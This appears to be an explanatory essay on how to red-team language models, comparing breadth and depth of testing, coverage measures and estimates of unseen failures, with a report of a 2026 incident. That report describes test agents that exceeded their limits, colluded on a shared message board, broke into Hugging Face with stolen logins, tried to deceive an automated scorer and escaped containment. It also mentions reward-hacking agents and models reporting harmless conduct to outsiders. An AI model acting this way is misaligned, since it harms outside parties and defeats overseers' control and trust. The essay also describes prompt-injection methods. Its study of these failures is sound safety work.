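Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of 10,000, so that about 100 people a day receive it. A red team that ran 30,000 similar conversations before release would have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and would see it three times on average. Finding it in testing could prevent about 100 cases a day after release, if the developer can fix the problem and the tests themselves do no harm.

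A count of violations is therefore harder to interpret in red teaming than for a rover. If a red team finds few failures, the model may be safe, or the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

### Testing for a named threat

A team with a limited number of tests is more likely to find a particular weakness if it aims all of them at that weakness. If a model fails 1% of such tests, a team that runs 1,000 of them is almost certain to find the weakness. If the team divides the 1,000 tests evenly among 100 suspected weaknesses, its chance of finding that particular one is about 10%.

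A clean result is also more informative. After n independent tests without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate in such tests is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 tests. After ten clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 26%. The team can also set a clear pass criterion in advance, such as no forwarded passwords in 1,000 attempts.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues argue in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) that automated testers should list their goals and report a success rate for each, where success means making the tested model fail. Most automated testers rely on a general content-safety model to decide whether an attack has worked. A tester trained this way might learn to draw out only profanity, even if the safety model can recognize many other harms. Safety models are also likely to miss newer problems, such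 as an agent leaking data.

Padmakumar and colleagues trained a small language model to pursue whatever attack goal a user describes in plain language. A larger model wrote examples of each goal and a marking scheme for the results. The trained tester succeeded more often than the untrained one, including on goals left out of its training. A targeted tester can thus move on to new threats fairly easily, but someone still has to name them. Nothing directs the tests towards a failure that nobody listed, just as nothing directs a rover towards a crater outside its target space.

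### Why breadth matters

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue for broad testing in *AUTOPI*. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so an agent is only as robust as its resistance to the most effective one. If an agent withstands two techniques in 95% and 90% of scenarios but a third in only 40%, a team that tests only the first two will greatly overestimate its robustness.

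Damianakis and Psounis cite a test by Google DeepMind in which the model Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When the attacker had to use one class of technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. They take this as a reason to check every technique separately. The result is equally good evidence for depth, because a search that was free to try anything missed weaknesses that a narrower search found.

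The breadth of red teaming also affects how well developers can fix a model. Developers often train a model on the attacks that a red team has found, which protects it least against attacks unlike those in the training data. Damianakis and Psounis cite a 2026 study by He and colleagues in which developers added attacks of only two main types to a model's training. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, so narrow testing can leave a model slightly more vulnerable to other attacks.

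### High success with poor coverage

The success rate of a set of tests says little about its coverage. Suppose an email agent has five weaknesses. Team A aims all of its 1,000 tests at the first weakness, while team B aims 200 at each:

| Weakness | Chance of failure per test | Failures found by A | Failures found by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards passwords | 90% | 900 | 180 |
| Deletes messages | 5% | 0 | 10 |
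| Makes payments | 4% | 0 | 8 |
| Reveals the calendar | 2% | 0 | 4 |
| Changes security settings | 1% | 0 | 2 |
| **Success rate** | | **90%** | **20.4%** |
| **Coverage** | | **1 of 5** | **5 of 5** |

If the developer fixes the password problem and both teams repeat their tests, team A finds no failures and might declare the agent safe, while team B still finds about 24.

Real testers show the same pattern. Damianakis and Psounis describe results from ASPIRE, another 2026 red-teaming system. A search that kept improving its successful attacks had a success rate of 45.5%, compared with 40.0% for a search that kept trying new attacks. But the search that tried new attacks found 81 distinct weaknesses, compared with 24 for the other.

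### Measuring coverage

Measuring coverage requires defining the space the tests are meant to cover, and one way to do this is with a taxonomy. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid that crosses 14 categories of harm with a list of attack styles. Each cell pairs one category with one style, and coverage is the share of cells for which the tester has found an attack.

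Measured coverage depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the space. Damianakis and Psounis use one with 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their tester, AutoPI, succeeded with 31 techniques (91%) but only 78 sub-techniques (59%). A failure that the taxonomy omits has no cell, so a tester could reach 100% coverage and still miss it. Sorting attacks into cells also introduces errors. A language model sorted AutoPI's attacks, and a single pass found 87% of the sub-techniques that a human check had confirmed.

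If only successful attacks count, coverage also depends on the model being tested. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI succeeded with nine of the 34 techniques, although its search was designed to try all of them. This is poor coverage if the aim is to collect varied failures, but a good sign for the model. Reporting both the techniques tried and those that worked would avoid this confusion.

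Another approach needs no taxonomy. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The diversity of an attack can then be defined as

1 − (average similarity to its nearest neighbours).

This measure can respond to differences that don't matter. Damianakis and Psounis warn that a tester can raise its score by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. Length also affects the score. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that before any training, the shortest third of attack pairs were about 0.24 to 0.26 apart on average, while the longest third were about 0.20 to 0.21 apart.

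The measure can also miss differences that do matter. In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared their tester of the same name with CALM, a tester rewarded for varying its words and sentences. CALM scored almost as well on word diversity, but most of its prompts were about assassins. The researchers therefore propose measuring topic diversity, using embeddings from a model that developers use to classify harmful content.

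To check this measure, they compared sets of prompts that covered many topics in one format with sets that covered one topic in many formats. The scores below are multiplied by 100:

| Measure | Many topics, one format | One topic, many formats |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence diversity | 20.9 to 27.2 | 25.7 to 49.7 |
| Topic diversity, LLaMA-Guard | 10.9 to 15.2 | 2.6 to 5.3 |
| Topic diversity, DuoGuard | 11.2 to 14.7 | 9.9 to 16.6 |

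Sentence diversity was mostly higher for the sets with only one topic, although a measure of breadth should be lower for those sets. Topic diversity clearly separated the two groups when LLaMA-Guard was the classifier, but not with another classifier. Even LLaMA-Guard may fail to distinguish between harms it never learned to recognize.

### Testers that seek variety

Wang and colleagues made variety part of the tester's goal. Their system sorts attacks into a grid and stores the good ones by cell. It trains several specialized testers, each rewarded for attacks that work and belong to an assigned cell. They tested it on models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-5-Chat and report a 27.63% improvement in coverage over earlier methods. Since the reward and the coverage score use the same grid, the result does not show how well the system would find failures outside it.

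Ding and colleagues compared RedTopic with eight other methods, giving each method 10,240 attempts. Five automated judges voted on whether each attempt had succeeded. To combine success with diversity, they added up the diversity scores of the successful attacks and divided by the number of attempts. For example, a tester with 80 successes in 100 attempts and an average diversity of 0.02 scores 1.6 per 100 attempts, while one with 40 successes and an average diversity of 0.14 scores 5.6.

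RedTopic improved this combined score for topics by about 50%. The score adds up distances, so this does not mean RedTopic found 50% more separate weaknesses. RedTopic's training also rewarded topic diversity directly. A separate check by Ding and colleagues is more convincing. They sorted the successful attacks into a standard list of harm categories, and RedTopic's were the most evenly spread of any tester that chose its own topics. One collection of ready-made prompts was spread even more evenly, but its prompts rarely succeeded. Among the earlier methods, topic diversity fell as the success rate rose.

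AutoPI lets the user choose between success and breadth. Its broad version tries every sub-technique in the taxonomy and then reworks the attempts that failed. Its narrow version keeps improving one attack that already works well. Damianakis and Psounis ran both on more than 940 scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for AI agents, with up to 529 attempts at each:

| Version | Scenarios in which the agent failed | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
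|---|---|---|
| Broad | 42.9% | 31 |
| Narrow | 67.0% | 20 |

The narrow version had found all 20 of its techniques by the 100th attempt. The broad version had found 24 by then and later found seven more, so stopping there would have hidden much of its advantage. But the broad version revealed few additional scenarios in which this agent could fail. Together, the two versions made the agent fail in about 71% of scenarios, only slightly more than the narrow version alone.

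The most successful rival, a trained tester called CtH, caused failures in about twice as many scenarios as the broad version of AutoPI but used only 21 techniques. More successes give a tester more chances to cover a technique, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared equal samples of 98 successes. AutoPI still covered an average of 22.9 techniques, against 16.5 for CtH. PIMiner, the best rival on this measure, was much closer at 20.4. The three rivals also succeeded with three techniques that never worked for AutoPI's broad version, so a broad search can also miss techniques that work.

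Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks to see whether their variety makes it safer. A developer would most want to know this, because coverage reduces harm only if it leads to better repairs.

### How trained testers narrow

In two November 2026 studies, Chris Tava examined what happens when a tester learns from its own successes. The first used a 14-billion-parameter language model as the attacker and a smaller model as the defender. The attacker received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 otherwise. After every two updates to the attacker, the defender learned to refuse the attacks that had worked.

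Tava measured how far apart the attacker's attempts at the same harmful request were. After 24 updates, the distance in the three runs was 63%, 61% and 63% of what it had been before training. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded at its first attempt rose from 0–4% to 58–85%.

In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied before they narrowed, with one reaching 166% of its original spread after two updates. Part of the later fall came from attacks getting longer, since longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs had kept between 68% and 72% of their original spread. The exact figures may be less certain than they look, because Tava decided to end the training after seeing intermediate results.

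The spread does not show how many kinds of attack remain. Two runs each kept 63% of their spread, but in one, a single family of attacks made up 79% of the attacker's successes by the end, while in the other, four families shared nearly all of them.

The follow-up study looked for the cause. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, repeated the experiment under three conditions, with one run of each:

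| | Defender learns | Defender stays fixed | Defender learns, attacker's learning rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread kept after 12 updates | 89% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Spread kept after 24 updates | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

A defender that kept learning seemed to delay the narrowing but did not prevent it. Halving the attacker's learning rate preserved more variety but lowered the success rate. Each condition was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

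Tava traces the narrowing to the reward. In all 72 comparisons from the earlier runs, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attacker's attempts were overall. New attacks that resembled earlier successes also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others. Rewarding only success therefore gives an attacker an incentive to repeat itself. This explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require changing the reward, which Tava did not do.

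The same study exposed a fault in another measure of diversity, one based on the overlap of three-word phrases. By the end of the run in which the defender learned at the normal rate, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. The measure stayed within 4% of its starting value because the rest of the wording still varied, so a team that relied on it would not have noticed the narrowing.

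### Petri and Bloom

Two of Anthropic's tools for testing language models illustrate the choice between breadth and depth. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 for broad audits. A researcher writes short instructions describing situations to try. An AI auditor then plays the users and simulates the tools in conversations with the model under test, and an AI judge scores each conversation for traits such as deception and power-seeking. In the first trial, the auditor tested each of 14 models with 111 instructions.

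*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), introduced two months later, measures one behaviour at a time. The researcher describes the behaviour precisely, and Bloom generates many situations that might bring it out. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that score at least 7.

The difference in depth is large. The table compares Bloom's first published tests with those in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026):

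| | Petri 2.0 | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 181 instructions | One described behaviour |
| Conversations per model | 362, or two per instruction | 300 per behaviour |
| Auditor's approach | Adapts, and can go back and try again | Runs the generated situations without going back |
| Main output | Transcripts and scores for many traits | How often the behaviour occurs |

Suppose only one of Petri's instructions brings out a certain behaviour, and does so in 1% of conversations. Petri's two conversations with that instruction have a 2% chance of revealing it. If the behaviour is equally common in the situations Bloom generates, Bloom's 300 conversations have a 95% chance. But Bloom runs them only if a researcher has already thought of the behaviour.

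Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend using Petri to discover behaviours and Bloom to measure them. In Petri's first trial, for example, Anthropic ran a broad audit with the full set of instructions and noticed that several models tried to report apparent wrongdoing by the organizations they were working for. Its researchers then ran targeted tests, varying the situation one feature at a time. They found that the attempts depended heavily on how much freedom the model's instructions gave it and on whether the organization's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report conduct that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic has since built Bloom into Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

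Both tools can miss behaviour that they were set up to test. Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the unmodified models. In the tenth case, self-promotion, the unmodified model behaved the same way. However, the results depended on which AI model ran the conversations. For one behaviour, the modified and unmodified models' scores differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but by about 6 when other models did. A low score from Bloom may therefore mean that the model running the conversations tested poorly.

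Petri has a similar problem because models often recognize that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. For version 2.0, Anthropic made the situations more realistic, which reduced how often Claude models recognized the tests by a median of 47%. But opportunities for misconduct appeared later and among more ordinary material, and some models missed them. Conversations in which a model missed the opportunity still count towards Petri's coverage, even though they did not test the behaviour.

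### Estimating what remains unseen

A taxonomy cannot show how many kinds of failure it leaves out. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey rainforest insects, because they can catch only some of them and will miss many rare species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' statistics to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and each kind of behaviour in the tested software corresponds to a species.

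The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the fraction of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once:

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

If a red team runs 1,000 tests and sees 12 kinds of failure exactly once, the estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The denominator includes every test, even those that found no failure or found a kind of failure that appeared several times.

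To see why this works, suppose that a kind of failure has probability p in each test. The chance of seeing it exactly once in n tests is n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all the kinds and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each term is the chance that the first n − 1 tests miss a kind and the nth test shows it. So the estimate equals, on average, the chance that the nth test shows a new kind. The chance is slightly lower for the following test, because the team has had one more test in which it might have seen that kind.

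A single estimate can still be well off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N),

where N is the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this comes to about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee allows the true chance to be as high as 17%. Bringing the limit down to one point would take about 257,000 tests. The guarantee covers every possible distribution of failures, and typical errors are smaller, but 1.2% is clearly not a precise figure.

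Such numbers are less of a problem in fuzzing. Böhme mentions a Google system that ran about 10 trillion tests a day. The estimate is still useful if a fuzzer has found no errors. The first input to expose an error would show a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of an error is no higher than the chance of new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as an upper bound on the remaining risk.

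Böhme also separates two meanings of coverage: the share of all kinds that the tests have found, and the share of inputs that belong to a kind already found. In the red-team example, the second figure is about 98.8%. The remaining 1.2% could be a single kind of failure that occurs in 1.2% of tests, or 1,000 kinds that each occur in about one test out of 83,000. The estimate is the same in both cases, and it doesn't measure how severe the unseen failures are.

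The two papers on hallucination, in which a language model makes false statements, use the same mathematics to estimate how much lies outside a model's training data. Their sample is the training data, whereas the sample in red teaming is a set of tests that someone chose. That selection causes a more serious problem than a small sample does.

### When tests do not resemble real use

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that all cases, including the next one, are drawn independently from the same source. It therefore predicts what one more test of the same kind would show, which matches what users will see only if the tests are a random sample of real use.

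Team A in the earlier example saw one kind of failure 900 times and no kind exactly once. Its estimate is therefore zero, although it missed four of the agent's five weaknesses. Team B saw every kind at least twice, so its estimate is also zero, and the estimate doesn't distinguish the thorough team from the narrow one. A trained tester that repeats its successes also gets a misleadingly low estimate, because the estimate approaches zero as the tester tries fewer new kinds.

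A red team that deliberately tries 500 strange situations users hardly ever create can make the opposite error. It may see many kinds of failure once each and greatly overestimate how often users will meet a new one. Anthropic similarly notes that Petri's scores depend on how many of the instructions could bring out each behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Adding 70 instructions, as version 2.0 did, can change the proportion of rare failures even if the model stays the same.

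Adaptive testing also breaks the assumption of independence, since each test depends on the results of earlier ones. Böhme examined this with AFL, a fuzzer that uses its earlier discoveries to create new inputs. In tests on six programs totaling 8.2 months of running time, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging, but the estimates cover what the same fuzzer would find if it kept running, not what an ordinary user or a different attacker would find.

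A developer could get a more relevant estimate for accidental failures by replaying a random sample of real conversations, with users' consent, and counting the kinds of failure that appear only once. The sample would have to be recent, because people change how they use a model. No such sample exists for deliberate attacks before release. An attacker who finds a working technique can use it every time, so a failure that makes up a tiny share of the tests could account for most of the harm in use.

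## Harm caused by tests, and by agents pursuing a goal during them

A rover that drives off a cliff harms mainly itself and its owner. When an AI system fails during a test, the harm can fall on outside parties whose computers it reaches, on the organization running the test, or on the people who read what it writes. Unlike the organization, the outside parties did not choose to run the test and do not benefit from the results.

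A developer that counts only its own losses can underestimate the risk of a test. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of an incident that would cause 1 unit of harm to the developer and 50 units to outside parties. The expected harm is 0.51 units, of which the developer bears only 0.01.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. It switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the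 models' full abilities.

Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, which agents also used to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, to investigate with the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

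OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other service, used login details that people had accidentally exposed online, and compromised OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's customer data was not affected. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began.

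### How a narrow goal led to a wide search

Goal-directed exploration is supposed to stop when the agent can do its task, but some of these agents' narrow tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board. GoOSE can also end up searching widely for a target it cannot reach, but it stays inside its safe set.

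The agents were also mistaken about how OpenAI would score them. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the software. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI was not running that check, so the flags would have earned full marks. The agents instead spent days trying to learn about the scorer and deceive it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

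METR analysed the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR estimated that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. These percentages are rough, because METR used AI to classify the motives, did not check the results in detail, and found the two main motives hard to separate. OpenAI's report instead emphasizes agents that wanted to cheat by finding the solutions.

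An agent looking for a solution can stop when it finds one, but an agent trying to learn how it will be judged may have reason to search more widely, examining the scorer, its own records, other agents' attempts and any company that might store them. In transductive active learning terms, the target space grew from one piece of software to almost anything that might contain a clue. Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

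Knowing the rules did not keep the search narrow either. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it."

Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but the website had no function for this. The agent explored its surroundings widely, took control of the computer and changed the time. It then received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

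Companies other than OpenAI have also had this problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that Anthropic has reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour by agents across the major AI companies.

### Whose goal directs the exploration

GoOSE's designers write the rule it follows and choose either its target or the oracle that proposes the target. A trained model, however, can choose what to investigate as it works. According to an older argument in AI alignment research, a capable agent will explore wherever doing so helps it achieve the objective it has learned, which may differ from the one its designers intended.

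If designers train an agent to reach the end of a maze and always mark the end with a green arrow, the agent may learn to look for green arrows instead. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it may explore skilfully until it finds the arrow. It has no reason to try both the arrow and the end of the maze to find out which one its designers wanted. Better exploration then helps the agent pursue the wrong objective without correcting it.

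The July incident fits the first half of this argument. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, while the agents mostly explored in ways that might earn them a passing score. But many of them had noted that the attack was out of scope, so learning more about what OpenAI wanted would probably not have been enough to stop them. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to the misconduct, and none that tried.

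One reply to the argument is that designers can make an agent uncertain about its objective, which would give it a reason to find out what people want as well as how to achieve it. Another is that people still control much of the exploration in ordinary training, because the training algorithm determines what data to collect across separate attempts and the agent explores only within each one. The message board weakened this separation because agents passed their findings to others that started later, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

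### Was containment at fault?

One could argue that the incident shows a failure of containment and provides little evidence about the effect of pursuing a goal. An exhaustive explorer, by trying every action, would also have tested the limits of its environment, and the shared service would have had the same weaknesses whatever the agents were trying to do.

There is good evidence that better protection would have helped. After a security alert on 27 June, OpenAI's staff found agents misusing the same service, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, and the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than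 1% of its earlier level.

But a goal can make containment more likely to fail, because a contained agent with a reason to leave can search for mistakes in its containment. By contrast, giving a rover a reason to leave its safe set does not make its safety model less accurate. Even if each contained agent had only a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, three out of 30,000 would succeed on average, and hundreds more could escape if those agents could share what they found.

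The danger therefore depended on the agents' motives as well as the containment. Removing impossible tasks from the test would probably have reduced the danger even with the same containment, because the message board dealt almost entirely with unsolved tasks. Better containment would also have reduced the danger, whatever the tasks were.

Containment failed again on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering. The mechanism for shutting the model down also failed, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models.

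### What a sealed test can show

OpenAI has since rebuilt its test environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes an offline environment for training and evaluation. OpenAI used goal-directed red teaming to test its containment, with its strongest models looking for ways out. The models found ways to escape from isolated virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

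OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out measures for research, internal use and public release. Training takes place without a live internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would limit the damage from an escape only after someone noticed it, and in July OpenAI took eight days to notice one. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

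A sealed test makes broad exploration less harmful because an agent can attack a copy of a system without affecting anyone who uses the real one. In the earlier break-even model, this lowers the harm per mapping contact, so it takes fewer tasks for a map to prevent as much harm as making it caused.

However, a sealed test is less like real use. An offline copy of the internet has no strangers who reply to emails and no websites that change overnight, so testing there can miss dangers that arise only outside it. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes the setting as artificial, as happened with Petri. OpenAI notes that its research settings differ from customer use, since a model in development may not have finished its safety training. A test without the usual safeguards can therefore make a product look more dangerous than it is.

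Suppose that real use contains 20 hazards, and a sealed test can reproduce 12 of them at one-tenth of the usual harm. Mapping those 12 does as much harm as 1.2 ordinary contacts. If an agent that knows about the 12 then does ten tasks, with a 5% chance of meeting any given remaining hazard in each, it would still meet an average of 3.2 of the other eight. The total harm is equivalent to 4.4 ordinary contacts, compared with 8.0 for an agent that starts without a map. The sealed test is worthwhile even though it misses 40% of the hazards, provided that nobody assumes the other eight are absent and removes the safeguards against them.

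### Harm to the people who read the outputs

Sealing off a model does not protect testers from what it writes, because a person checking whether it will describe child abuse or encourage suicide has to read its answers. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Alice Qian Zhang and colleagues (2024) raised the psychological effects of this work as a subject for research. They cited studies of related jobs, such as content moderation and data labelling, but noted that few if any studies had examined red teaming itself.

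*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) argues that red teaming also puts a particular strain on testers because they have to take part in the conversation. A tester may have to play someone who wants to hurt others, and keep adapting that role until the model gives a harmful answer. A content moderator usually judges material that someone else has produced. The paper treats the unmet mental health needs of red teamers as a workplace safety problem.

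To find ways of protecting red teamers, Pendse and colleagues look to actors, mental health professionals, conflict photographers and content moderators, whose work makes similar demands. They propose measures for both employers and individual testers, so that testers do not have to manage the effects alone. The comparison makes harm plausible and suggests what might help, but it does not establish how often red teamers suffer lasting harm or how much of it these measures would prevent.

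When testers read a fixed number of outputs, their exposure to disturbing material depends mainly on the topics, so wider coverage does not always increase it. Suppose a team reads 1,400 harmful outputs, 100 from each of 14 categories, and three of those categories are seriously disturbing. It would read 300 disturbing outputs. A team that read 1,400 outputs from just one of the three disturbing categories would see 1,400, while a team that tested only for leaked passwords would see none. But if the broad team read 1,400 outputs in every category, it would see 4,200 disturbing ones.

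Developers can reduce this exposure by having AI models write the attacks and judge the results, with people checking only a sample. If people read 5% of 4,200 disturbing outputs, they see 210. However, the AI judges may miss something. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts from the July incident, and some of these agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. In one case, the AI analysis did not make clear that an agent in the incident had been deceptive when it used stolen login details to submit malicious code under a harmless description. People may therefore still need to read the most serious cases themselves, and these are often the most disturbing.
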